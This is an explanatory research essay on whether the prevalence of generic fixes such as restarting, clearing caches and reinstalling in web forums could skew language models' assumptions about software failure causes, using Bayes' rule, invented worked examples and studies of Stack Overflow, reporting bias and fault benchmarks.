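# How the frequency of fixes in web forums shapes language models' assumptions about the causes of failure

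## The question and the ideas it rests on

Troubleshooting means finding the fault behind a failure and repairing it. Much of the written record of this work is in web forums, where one person describes a failure and others suggest what to do. Common suggestions include restarting the machine, reinstalling the program and clearing its cache, the temporary files it keeps to save time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a lot of this kind of text, and people now ask them about the same failures. The question is whether how often these fixes appear in forums leads models to wrong assumptions about why things break.

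In a typical case, after an update to version 8.28, Twitter's Android app opened for a second and then crashed. In *Latest Twitter for Android update crashing immediately on launch*, Li told people who had already updated to clear the app's storage and cache, which got it running again. The next release, 8.28.1, ended the crashes for all users.

### Symptom, cause and fix

The symptom is what the user sees, here an app that closes as soon as it opens. The cause is the fault that produces the symptom, and the fix is whatever action makes the symptom go away. Clearing the cache worked, but that doesn't show that the cached files were damaged, because the release introduced the fault. Perhaps the new code could not handle data left over from the old version, in which case clearing that data would help even if it was undamaged.

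Clearing a cache is a generic fix, meaning an action that someone can try without knowing the cause. Forums have no monopoly on these. Google's *Fix an installed app that isn't working on a Pixel phone* lists restarting, updating, force-stopping the app, clearing its cache, clearing its data and uninstalling it, with a restart after each step. The list is the same for an app that crashes, one that will not open and one that will not respond, so it holds very little information about which fault is present. (A cheap fix may still deserve to come first, whatever the likely cause.)

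Two recent failures show how loosely a fix and a cause can be connected. In October 2026 the Google Home app began showing errors, and Google acknowledged a bug. Rao (2026), in *Google Home is acting up, but Google's already got a fix*, reports that one user got the app working by clearing its cache and storage and switching to a different Wi-Fi network, so it is unclear which change mattered. A few days earlier, badly formatted data from a Google analytics service had crashed thousands of iPhone apps at launch. Google repaired the bug within a couple of hours, but Gangwar (2026), in *Thousands of iOS apps started crashing because of Google (wait, what?)*, reports that caching kept the crashes going for several more hours. Root cause analysis, the search for the fault that started a failure, leads back to the analytics service in this case, even though caching prolonged the crashes.

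Generic fixes such as reinstalling an app sometimes do damage. Version 5.2.2 of Google Authenticator, an app that generates login codes, crashed at launch on some iPhones on November 30, 2026. Google traced the crashes to a bug in the update that affected only users of iOS 27. Reinstalling the app would have meant first deleting it, which Sharma (2026) warned in *Google Authenticator update is crashing, locking iPhone users out of their accounts* could permanently erase codes stored only on the phone.

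### Base rates, priors and Bayes' rule

The base rate of a cause is the share of failures of a given kind that it accounts for. If a defect in the new code causes 25 of every 100 crashes after an update, that cause has a base rate of 25%. A prior is the probability that a person or a model gives to each cause before considering the evidence in a particular case. Someone who knew only the base rates would do well to use them as the prior.

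Then evidence arrives, for instance a line in the program's log. Its likelihood under a given cause is how probable that line would be if that cause were the true one. The posterior is the probability of each cause once the evidence is in, and Bayes' rule gives it:

P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". In practice, we multiply each cause's prior by its likelihood, add up the products, and divide each product by the total.

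This example and its figures are invented. An application fails to start after an update, and there are four possible causes: A, damaged cached files; B, a wrong configuration; C, a defect in the new code; and D, an incompatible dependency, which is other software that the application needs but that no longer works with it. The forum share of a cause, q, is the fraction of forum answers that imply it, so "clear the cache" counts towards A. The reference share, p, is the fraction of failures due to that cause, among failures whose cause has been established. A log line is then found that has a likelihood of 0.6 under C and 0.2 under each of the other causes.

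| Cause | Forum share (q) | Reference share (p) | Likelihood of the log line | Posterior from forum prior | Posterior from reference prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: damaged cached files | 50% | 20% | 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2 | 41.7% | 13.3% |
| B: wrong configuration | 20% | 30% | 0.2 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| C: defect in the new code | 10% | 25% | 0.6 | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| D: incompatible dependency | 20% | 25% | 0.2 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

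With the forum shares as the prior, the product for A is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the product for C is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The four products add up to 0.24, so A has a probability of 41.7% and C has 25%. With the reference shares as the prior, the products are 0.04 for A and 0.15 for C, out of a total of 0.30, so A has 13.3% and C has 50%. The most likely cause changes from A to C, although the log line and its likelihoods are the same. Replacing a prior with a better one is called prior correction.

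The log line is three times as probable under C as under A, but the forum prior makes A five times as probable as C, so the line only narrows A's lead. A second log line, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise C to 50% and lower A to 27.8%. A bad prior therefore does the most harm when there is little evidence, such as when a user describes a crash to a chatbot in one sentence, but it might hardly matter with a long and informative log.

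The model share, m, is the probability a language model gives a cause when told only the symptom. The skew is the model share minus the reference share. A model that reproduced the forum shares would have a skew of plus 30 percentage points on A and minus 15 on C. Whether any real model does this has to be measured.

### Why text is a poor guide to frequency

In 2013 Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, gave the name reporting bias to the mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it happens. They compared counts from roughly a trillion words of web text with what anyone knows of the world. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. Their transport figures come closer to the present subject, because they concern failures with an official tally. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes in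 2006 and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. (The web counts are not confined to one country or one year, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is enormous.)

They attribute the mismatch to people's tendency to leave out what their listeners already expect and say more about what they themselves value or find interesting. The bias also varies by genre, with sports pages over-reporting sport.

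This account does not obviously predict an excess of generic fixes in forums. If anything, it predicts too much text about unusual faults, and a stale cache is an ordinary one. Genre offers a better argument, because forum answers usually come from people who cannot see the machine, and they may favour fixes that anyone can try at home. Other pressures push in the opposite direction. As Sharma noted, people complained about the Authenticator bug on Google's support forums and on Reddit within a day, and a fault that hits many people at once could easily be over-represented. Establishing the direction of the bias therefore requires counting.

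A model could in principle correct for a biased record. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models on 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a possible event than to an impossible one ("The laptop bought the teacher"). They were less consistent in preferring likely events to unlikely but possible ones, and Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation. Diagnosis requires this second kind of comparison, since all four causes in the example are possible and only their frequencies differ. However, the newest of the five models dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable.

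The evidence is mixed on whether larger models overcome reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones overcome certain types of reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested models that handle images and text together on things that captions tend to leave out, such as counts and spatial relations. More data, bigger models and more languages did not supply the missing skills by default, but annotations collected for the purpose did help. The two findings are compatible. Kamath and colleagues set colour aside because a model can piece it together from common parts more easily than it can the skills they tested. Base rates of failure look more like counts and spatial relations than like colour,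 since forum posts seldom mention how common a cause is, but this is a guess.

### Why a model would pick up the forum shares

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss.

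In the invented example, suppose the corpus follows a description of the crash with an answer implying A half the time, B a fifth of the time, and so on, matching the forum shares. If each answer counts as a single prediction, a model whose probabilities match the forum shares has an average loss of 1.22, using natural logarithms. A model whose probabilities match the reference shares, which are the accurate ones, has a loss of 1.46. Training would therefore move the second model away from the accurate shares and toward the forum's.

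In general, the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's, so the loss is lowest when the two match. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out this identity and concludes that a model learns well-calibrated confidence when its training data represent the true task distribution. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, claims given a 70% probability turn out to be true 70% of the time. Forum answers may well not represent the true task distribution.

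Real training never reaches the perfect minimum, but calibration doesn't require it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a simple rescaling of a model's probabilities would lower the loss, training has not yet reached even a local minimum. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from tokens to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. This matters here because "clear the cache" and "wipe the temporary files" should count as one answer. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the responses with how often its answer was right. Across more than 650 evaluations, models fresh from pretraining were nearly always well calibrated, provided that they answered directly. However, the questions were trivia and mathematics, where most of what people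 write is presumably correct, so a model that matches the text would also mostly match the facts.

Bayes' rule is the easiest way to see why language models favour common text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply it to next-word prediction, where the best continuation maximises P(input | output) × P(output). When the input leaves several outputs open, the more common one has an advantage, and their experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 support this. They do not claim that a model calculates a prior and a likelihood. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue that a Bayesian description is useful even for a system that roughly approximates Bayesian inference, and that researchers can use one to recover a model's implicit priors.

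This argument alone is not enough to forecast how any actual chatbot will behave, because a pretraining corpus also contains manuals, bug trackers and engineers' accounts of outages, and because a model learns frequencies conditional on context. A question worded like a forum post may elicit forum-like answers where a stack trace would not. The example assumes the extreme case, in which m equals q.

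The other is post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred or correct answers instead of training it to match text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one small model, Mistral 7B. The version tuned on human-style preferences between answers was badly miscalibrated, while the original and a version tuned only to imitate good answers were better calibrated. They also found that reasoning step by step before answering can make a model miscalibrated.

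None of this settles whether post-training would increase or reduce the skew. Post-trained models are typically overconfident, which could raise a 50% share for damaged cached files. But post-training also reduces some errors that models copy from their training data, such as common misconceptions, and rewarding correct diagnoses might also reduce errors in base rates. The mathematics of pretraining gives a good reason to look for a skew in today's assistants, but it cannot show that one exists.

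### Three claims to test separately

The suspicion about forums and models breaks into three claims:

1. Forums over-represent generic fixes: the causes that such fixes imply have larger forum shares than reference shares.
2. Models inherit the excess: their model shares depart from the reference shares in the direction of the forum shares, and the training text is the reason.
3. The inherited skew harms diagnosis: models name the wrong cause, in cases where a better prior would have led them to the right one.

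Any of these claims can be true without the next. Forums might be badly skewed, but post-training might remove the effect. A model might start from a poor prior but recover as soon as it reads the log. A model could also suggest clearing the cache too often for reasons unrelated to forums, which would make the second claim false and the third partly true.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021), a study of how language models learn colours, tested the hypothesis that models inherit reporting bias from their training data. It checked for the bias in the text before testing the models, which is a sensible order to follow. It also warns that an earlier study took its true colours from word pairs in Wikipedia, so that study's ground truth suffered from reporting bias too. Reference shares taken from forum threads marked "solved" would risk the same mistake. In the Twitter crash, for example, clearing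 the cache would have been enough for the thread to be marked "solved". No study found so far tests all three claims together.

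## Counting the fixes in forum answers

To find out whether forums over-represent generic fixes, someone first has to count what forum answers recommend. No study found so far has done this for restarting, clearing caches and reinstalling. The closest are two studies of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. One recorded the fix for each of 465 failures, and the common fixes were nothing like restarting.

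### Drawing and coding a sample

The researcher first chooses a symptom and a site, such as Java programs that fail to build, on Stack Overflow. (Building means turning source code into a program that runs.) The symptom should be narrow enough that someone can later establish what usually causes it. The researcher then lists the threads that report it, usually using tags, the topic labels that people attach to their questions. Searching for phrases like "clear the cache" would bias the sample towards threads that contain the fix the researcher wants to count.

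A random sample from this list keeps the work manageable. The usual formula for its size is

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ e²

where s is the expected share, e is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a share near 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is about 384. That margin is useless for a fix that makes up only 5% of answers, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 456 threads. The formula also assumes independent observations. Ten answers in one thread don't qualify, since people who answer late have usually read the earlier replies.

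Two coders then read each thread and write down every fix proposed in the answers. "Restart it, and if that fails, check the version number" contains two fixes, and their order is worth recording. The coders also note whether the person who asked reported success and whether the answer gives a reason. Deleting a folder is a generic fix, but an answerer who recommends this because they saw in the log that a file in the folder is incomplete has also named a cause.

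The coders work separately and then compare their results. Raw agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose that each coder marks 10 of 100 answers as generic, and that they agree on 92 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 82, because both coders choose "not generic" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

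κ = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

Agreement of 92% can coincide with a mediocre kappa. A study of generic fixes should report kappa separately for that category, because good agreement on common categories could hide disagreement about generic fixes.

### Which answers to count

The share of generic fixes in the same threads can vary greatly depending on whether one counts answers, accepted answers, upvotes or copies in a pretraining corpus. In an invented example, 80 of 200 answers recommend a generic fix and the other 120 recommend a specific one. Askers accepted 18 of the generic answers and 72 of the specific ones. The generic answers average six upvotes and three copies in the corpus, and the specific ones average three upvotes and one copy.

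| Unit | Generic | Specific | Generic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Accepted answers | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Upvotes | 480 | 360 | 57% |
| Copies in a pretraining corpus | 240 | 120 | 67% |

The forum share, q, therefore depends on which unit the researcher counts. Accepted answers are the best evidence of what worked, since the person with the failure chose them. Upvotes come mostly from later readers, whose failures may have had other causes. Views show what people came across, but a site typically counts them per thread, so an answer at the bottom gets as much weight as the one at the top.

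Copies in a pretraining corpus are the most relevant unit for a language model. Other websites republish forum threads, and the people who assemble a corpus remove some of the duplicates. Length matters as well, because "try restarting" has very few tokens. (Whether such counts predict what a model assumes is a separate problem.)

### What programmers accept on Stack Overflow

In *Understanding Build Issue Resolution in Practice* (2020), Lou, Chen and colleagues studied failures in Maven, Ant and Gradle, three tools that build Java programs. They used tags to find Stack Overflow threads posted from July 2008 to December 2019, kept the 25,814 with an accepted answer, and randomly sampled 1,080 of those.

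Two of the researchers labelled each thread with its symptom and its fix. They disagreed on 25.65% of the threads, and a third person settled the conflicts. That rate is fairly high, but they were choosing among dozens of labels and could add new ones. Of the 1,080 threads, 444 asked how to do something, and 171 were unusable because they weren't about building or because the accepted answer didn't help. Only 465 (43%) described a failure.

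The most frequent fixes were these:

| Fix | Share of the 465 failures |
|---|---|
| Correct the settings of a plugin (an add-on to the build tool) | 18.27% |
| Add a missing dependency | 13.54% |
| Correct the version of a dependency | 7.10% |
| Add a repository (an online store of packages) to search | 7.10% |
| Exclude a conflicting dependency | 6.67% |
| All fixes to plugin and dependency code, including those above | 67.96% |

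Some of these repairs are very specific. In one thread, an Android app build failed with an error message that gave little more than "non-zero exit value 1". The app had too many files of compiled code, and the accepted fix was to turn on one of a plugin's 82 options. Enabling an option of this kind fixed seven of the twelve failures with that symptom.

Lou and colleagues list the fixes for each symptom, and restarting, clearing a cache and reinstalling are not among them. However, the list leaves out any fix that resolved fewer than three failures with the same symptom. It covers 272 of the 465 failures, so some of the others could have been fixed in these ways. For 79.78% of the failures, the fix was an edit of no more than ten lines to the build script, the file of instructions for the build tool. Restarts, cache clearing and reinstalls could therefore account for at most about 20% of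 the failures, and probably account for much less, since that 20% also includes longer edits and repairs to the source code.

One listed fix, changing the version of the build tool, is a borderline case. It resolved at least 21 failures, or 4.5%. People can update a tool without any idea what is wrong, and Google lists updating among its steps for a misbehaving Pixel app. But someone who moves to a particular version because the script uses a feature that the old one lacks has diagnosed the problem. The coders would need a rule for classifying version changes before they started.

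In the other study, *An Empirical Study of Package Management Issues via Stack Overflow*, Islam, Gaikovina Kula and colleagues (2022) sampled 1,131 questions about the package managers Maven, npm and NuGet, which download and install the other software a project needs. They coded the type of question, its underlying cause and the kinds of information in the accepted answer. They did not code the fix, so the study doesn't show what share of the fixes were generic.

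The fixes are hard to count because only 506 of the 1,131 questions had an accepted answer. Between 43% and 45% of those answers, depending on the package manager, included a link to another page, so anyone classifying the fixes would often have to follow the link to a page that may no longer exist. The categories of cause are too broad to help much. The largest, "package management tool usage", covers 64% to 72% of the questions and includes installation, configuration and even cost, so a stale cache and a mistyped setting could both be counted under it.

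Sampling also needs care when a study combines several tools. Islam and colleagues drew their sample from 114,834 questions. Maven accounted for 65% of those questions but only a third of the sample. Weighting each tool by its number of questions in the full set lowers the share of questions about error messages from 31.5% to 29.9%. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a fix that is common with one tool and rare with the others.

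The agreement scores are high, with kappas of 0.87 for question types and 0.96 for causes. Three researchers calculated each score from 30 questions before two of them labeled the rest. If generic fixes made up 5% of answers, 30 questions would contain only one or two, too few to show whether coders can agree about them.

The best available count suggests that generic fixes are a small minority of accepted answers about build failures. That count covers programmers, who can edit the broken file. The stereotype of forum advice comes from forums for phone and laptop owners, who usually can't make that kind of repair, and there is no comparable count for those forums.

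### Generic fixes in use

Programmers use generic fixes whether or not accepted forum answers recommend them. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, interviewed 15 developers about lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package installed. One developer who uses npm said that when cached files cause trouble, people mostly delete the lockfile and the "node_modules" folder, which holds the downloaded packages, and then install everything again.

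Another developer followed the same routine on a Mac and could no longer install anything. The same person had once fixed a bad update by copying one package's entry from an older lockfile. That repair required knowing which package was at fault, the sort of detail that makes an answer specific.

Novices also reinstall, with less success. *Open Source Software Development Tool Installation* (Salerno, Treude and Thongtanunam, 2024) reports on 24 recorded sessions in which 18 students installed programming tools. Students tried reinstalling in four sessions, and it worked in one. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. In five sessions, students could not tell what the installer was doing, so they opened a new terminal tab (a fresh window for typing commands), which they found helpful.

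The researchers also surveyed a larger group of students. Of the 144 who replied, 77 said they usually reinstall when an installation goes wrong, while 48 selected changing the version of a tool. This differs sharply from Stack Overflow, although the two groups and their problems also differ. One explanation is that people try generic fixes on their own and write to a forum only when these have failed.

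### From a failure to a forum answer

Most failures never reach a forum. When restarting the computer fixes a problem, for example, no one starts a thread about it. Lou and colleagues point out that developers often turn to Stack Overflow after documentation and web searches haven't helped. They suggest that the most frequent errors in their sample tend to be the hard ones, not necessarily the ones that happen most often.

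The people who ask are not typical either. Huang and Wang (2024), in *Build Issue Resolution from the Perspective of Non-Contributors*, argue that people who work on an open-source project raise its build problems in the project's own issue tracker. They infer that Stack Overflow questions about building a project come mostly from outsiders trying to get it running on their own machines. If so, these questions would over-represent faults in local setups and under-represent faults in the project's code.

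Huang and Wang studied failures before this selection by having 31 students build 12 open-source projects and log what went wrong. Missing or incompatible components caused most of the 303 problems the students reported, and stale files from an earlier build caused conflicts in only two of the projects. That count may understate how often stale files cause failures on machines that have been in use for years, because the students worked on newly created virtual machines (simulated computers with no history), which had far less time to collect such files.

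The next filter is whether the problem gets solved. The students left 60.1% of their problems unsolved. On forums, the share solved varies with the subject, and the best data come from the support forum for nf-core, a collection of ready-made programs for analysing scientific data. Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems*, found that 412 of its 895 threads (46.03%) had an accepted answer. Threads that mention cloud computing had one 34.34% of the time, compared with 49.35% for the others. For threads tagged with MultiQC, a program that compiles quality reports, the rate was 76.70%.

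These differences distort any count of accepted answers. Based on these rates, cloud threads made up 22.1% of all threads but 16.5% of accepted answers, while MultiQC threads made up 11.5% and 19.2%. A researcher who looked only at accepted answers would underestimate the share of cloud problems by a quarter, even if every diagnosis were correct. Alam and colleagues think that cloud questions are hard to settle because they depend so much on local credentials, storage and other details that strangers can't see.

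Threads whose question included a block of code or log output were also more likely to have an accepted answer (49.92%, against 38.41% for the rest). Detailed questions probably also attract more specific answers. If so, accepted answers would contain fewer generic fixes than answers as a whole, but nobody has checked this.

Weighting threads by views would not correct for the selection. On the nf-core forum, threads with an accepted answer had a median of 122 views, compared with 107 for threads without one. One question about MultiQC had 1,047 views and no replies. Its readers may have tried something, but the forum has no record of what they tried.

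Later readers then decide which answers rank highest. Generic fixes have an advantage because anyone can try them. In the Stack Overflow sample, 115 of the 465 failures had a fix that worked for no other failure with the same symptom. Such an answer probably wouldn't help a reader who arrives with that symptom, whereas clearing a cache at least takes little effort to try. If readers upvote what worked for them, generic answers should collect votes from people with many different faults. The Stack Overflow studies can't confirm this prediction because neither weighted its answers by votes.

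Finally, answers stay online after the software they describe has changed. One developer whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed had followed a Stack Overflow recommendation not to keep a lockfile in the project's shared code. The recommendation had since changed, but the developer had never revisited the choice. One student in the installation study distrusted forums because their answers could be out of date, and preferred the official website.

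Specific fixes seem to age quickly. Lou and colleagues mention a program that repaired builds by imitating past fixes. In earlier work, Lou and others had tested it a year later with the same examples and found it less than half as effective, perhaps partly because the examples were out of date. Generic advice such as "restart the computer" does not go out of date in this way. Over ten or fifteen years, the old answers that still work could become more and more generic, even if people wrote the same mixture of specific and generic answers every year.

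People tend to try easy fixes before posting, which should filter generic fixes out of forums, while votes and age should favour them. Because these effects oppose each other, guessing the overall direction of the bias is risky. A count that records the date, the votes and what the asker had already tried could separate some of them.

### Why a restart can work without revealing the cause

Some faults are transient, meaning that they appear only under particular conditions. A common kind is the race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Retrying the operation may be enough to get past such a fault. Other faults build up over time, such as a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking up memory without releasing it. Restarting returns the program to its starting state, which is usually the state its developers tested best.

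*Microreboot* (2004), by Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, turned this into a method of repair. The researchers modified an auction website so that its parts could restart separately. Most parts restarted in about half a second, compared with 19 seconds for the whole server process. An automatic manager restarted the smallest suspect part first. If the errors continued, it restarted larger parts, then the operating system, and finally called a human. The manager did very little diagnosis, and the researchers note that operators of large websites often restore service first and look for the cause afterwards.

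The researchers then deliberately introduced 26 kinds of fault. By their count, the small restarts dealt with 19, although some also needed repairs to the database. Most of the other seven needed a restart of the server process or the operating system. These proportions do not apply to ordinary software, because the researchers chose the faults on the advice of colleagues in industry and had redesigned the website to make restarts safe.

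In the experiment, the same small restart cured a deadlock (two operations that each wait for the other forever), an infinite loop, a memory leak and a temporary error. If a restart is certain to work for all four, the likelihood of its success is 1 under each cause, and by Bayes' rule the posterior probability of each cause equals its prior. Knowing only that the restart worked therefore doesn't help identify which of the four was the cause.

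In two cases the fault disappeared by itself after the first request failed. Someone who had restarted the machine at that moment would have credited the restart and might well have accepted the answer that recommended restarting.

A restart can also fix a problem only temporarily. When Candea and colleagues introduced memory leaks into two parts of the website, restarts freed the memory, but the leaks remained and it ran low again minutes later. They report that some of the largest American financial companies restarted their servers every day for this reason. Forum threads rarely show what happened over the following week, so an accepted answer may describe a fix that did not last.

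### Converting fixes into causes

In the example of the app that would not start, each answer that said "clear the cache" counted towards damaged cached files as the cause. This is the simplest rule, but clearing a cache can work even when the cached files are not the underlying problem, as in the Twitter crash.

Netlify, a company that builds and hosts websites, has a support thread for sites that fail to build unless someone clears the cache. One fix in that thread, unrelated to caches, was to change "&" to "&&" in the user's configuration so that two programs ran one after the other instead of at the same time. A post on jmmv.dev (2020), about software in general, traces the habit of running a "clean build", which discards earlier output and starts again, to subtle bugs that engineers introduce into build files. A clean build gets people working again without removing the bug from the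 file.

The npm routine is also ambiguous because it makes two changes. Deleting the packages removes any damaged files, while deleting the lockfile lets npm choose new versions of the dependencies. If the program then works, either change could have fixed it.

Bayes' rule handles this, given two kinds of information: how common each cause is, and how often the fix works for each cause. Suppose that stale files cause 100 failures and incompatible dependencies cause another 100. Clearing the cache resolves 95% of the stale-file faults and 30% of the dependency faults. (All of these figures are invented.) It therefore succeeds 95 + 30 = 125 times, and the share of successes that were really dependency faults is

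30 ÷ 125 = 24%

A coder who attributed every successful cache clear to stale files would be wrong about a quarter of the time. In the app example, the forum share was 50% for damaged cached files and 20% for incompatible dependencies. If all the answers behind the 50% were cache clears that had worked, moving 24% of them to incompatible dependencies would change the shares to 38% and 32%.

Transient faults make the correction larger. If the count also includes 100 failures that would have gone away whatever anyone did, clearing the cache appears to succeed 225 times. Stale files then account for 42% of these apparent successes, dependencies for 13% and transient faults for 44%.

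A failed fix gives more evidence about the cause than a successful one. With only the two original groups, clearing the cache fails for 5 of the stale-file faults and 70 of the dependency faults, so a failure raises the probability of a dependency fault from 50% to 93% (70 ÷ 75). A success lowers it only to 24%. Coders should therefore record remarks such as "I have already cleared the cache", which are easy to skip because they appear in the question and not in the answers.

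These figures also show how strong the selection could be. If all 200 people clear the cache before writing to a forum, the 125 whose problem this fixes never write, and only the other 75 do. The forum would then contain no successful cache clears, even though clearing the cache had fixed most of the failures. The Stack Overflow results are equally compatible with this selection and with generic fixes being of little use for broken builds, so counting fixes can't show which explanation is right.

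The correction applies only to fixes that worked. When an answerer suggests clearing the cache and nobody reports back, the suggestion shows what the answerer thought was worth trying, but there is no reported success to divide among possible causes. A careful study would report these suggestions separately, particularly because language models are trained on them along with the confirmed fixes.

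The 24% also depends heavily on assuming that the two causes are equally common. If dependency faults were nine times as common as stale files, they would account for 74% of the successful cache clears. Researchers could measure the success rates by introducing a known fault and then trying each fix, as Candea and colleagues did with restarts. To estimate how common each cause is, they would need data on failures that somebody has traced to their source.

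## Finding how often each cause occurs

Researchers have traced the causes of many failures in software builds, open-source projects and cloud services. But every collection leaves out some failures, and those that end with a restart or a cleared cache are among the most likely to be missing. Using such a collection to estimate how often each cause occurs can make forums look more biased than they are.

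### Measuring the gap

Total variation distance expresses the difference between two sets of shares as a single number:

TV = ½ × Σ |q − p|

The distance between the forum and reference sets is half the sum of the absolute differences between each cause's share in the two sets. Halving the sum avoids counting each shift twice, because every percentage point that one cause gains must come from another. The distance is 0 if the two sets match and 1 if they have no cause in common.

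In the invented example of the app that would not start, the differences are 30, 10, 15 and 5 percentage points. They add up to 60, and half of that gives a distance of 0.30. This means 30% of the forum's answers would have to move to other causes for the forum to match the reference.

The log ratio, log₂(q ÷ p), shows which causes account for the difference between the forum shares (q) and the reference shares (p). A value of +1 means that a cause's forum share is double its reference share, and −1 means that it is half.

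| Cause | Forum share (q) | Reference share (p) | q ÷ p | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: damaged cached files | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | +1.32 |
| B: wrong configuration | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | −0.58 |
| C: defect in the new code | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | −1.32 |
| D: incompatible dependency | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | −0.32 |

The forum shares overstate A and understate C by the same factor, 2.5, although the gap is 30 percentage points for A and only 15 for C. The factor matters because Bayes' rule multiplies odds. Starting from the forum shares multiplies the odds of A against C by 2.5 ÷ 0.4 = 6.25, whatever evidence comes later. Cancelling this error would take nearly two extra log lines like the one in the example.

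Two small samples will usually be some distance apart even if they come from the same population. For example, two random samples of 100 failures from a population with the reference shares above would be about 0.10 apart on average. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without the sample sizes.

### What counts as an established cause

If a test fails before a repair and passes afterward, that is strong evidence that the repair worked. Researchers in automated program repair, who build software that fixes bugs, depend on such tests. *Automated Program Repair* (Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's benchmarks as bugs paired with the patches developers wrote for them, plus test cases that define how the program should behave.

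To write the test, someone has to reproduce the failure at will. That rules out many intermittent faults and faults that exist only on one person's machine. A passing test also doesn't prove that the patch removed the cause. Some researchers accept any patch that passes the tests, while others also require it to be equivalent to the developer's patch.

In fault injection, experimenters know the cause of a failure for certain because they introduced it themselves, as Candea and colleagues did with their auction website. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) presents RCAEval, a benchmark of this kind for applications made up of many small cooperating programs. RCAEval grew out of the datasets Pham used to test new diagnosis methods.

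The designers of such a benchmark decide how often each fault occurs. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, report that one RCAEval suite has five types of fault and another, on the same three applications, has six. If every type has the same number of cases, adding the sixth lowers each type's share from 20% to 16.7%. This may not matter for comparing diagnosis methods, which is the benchmark's purpose. Hu and colleagues found that the mix of faults affected only comparisons that were already close. But the mix contains no information about how often faults occur in real systems, and it omits every fault that the designers didn't think to inject.

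An operator's incident report describes a failure that happened by itself. Operators write reports about failures they noticed and considered serious, so a fault on one customer's laptop won't appear. Many reports also give no cause.

Where there is no test, an expert can judge what caused a failure by reading the record of it. Catolino, Palomba and colleagues did this in *Not All Bugs Are the Same* (2019), using bug reports from Mozilla, Apache and Eclipse, three large families of open-source projects. Two researchers sorted the reports into nine categories. Their agreement, on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.65 in the first round to 0.96 in the third.

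Experts can agree and still misunderstand the software. An early example in the article is a report about "WALs" in HBase, a database. In HBase these are write-ahead logs, which record changes so that the database can recover from a crash. Catolino and colleagues took the letters to stand for the World Atlas of Language Structures. (The same report shows another difficulty. Developers marked it as resolved in September 2017 and reopened it in October 2018, because the bug was still there.)

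Catolino and colleagues sampled only reports that developers had marked as fixed and closed, since those contain enough information to identify a cause. Reports of failures that went away after a restart, or that nobody could reproduce, would rarely be marked as fixed.

### Benchmarks that contain only code changes

Defects4J and SWE-bench are poor sources of reference shares because they include only problems that were fixed by changing code. Defects4J is a well-documented collection of bugs in small Java libraries, and 44 of the 118 papers that Renzullo and colleagues reviewed contain results on it. Each of its bugs comes with a developer's patch to the source code. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub issues that a code change resolved. Nobody writes a patch for a stale or damaged cache on a user's laptop or for an installation that stopped halfway, so both collections omit these failures,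 however common they are.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the app in the example fails 100 times, with causes in the reference proportions. Developers fix some of these failures by changing code, and only those enter the benchmark. The numbers in the middle column below are invented.

| Cause | All failures | Repaired by a code change | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: damaged cached files | 20 | 0 | 0% |
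| B: wrong configuration | 30 | 10 | 20% |
| C: defect in the new code | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| D: incompatible dependency | 25 | 15 | 30% |

The distance between the forum shares and the benchmark shares is 0.50, although the true distance is 0.30. An unbiased forum, whose answers matched all 100 failures, would still be 0.30 away from the benchmark. A researcher could therefore find a skew of 0.30, the same size as the true one in the example, where none existed.

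The log ratio for A is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Adding a small number to every count is a common remedy, but here it would hide the fact that the cause had no chance of appearing in the sample. The remedy makes sense when a cause is so rare that the sample missed it by chance.

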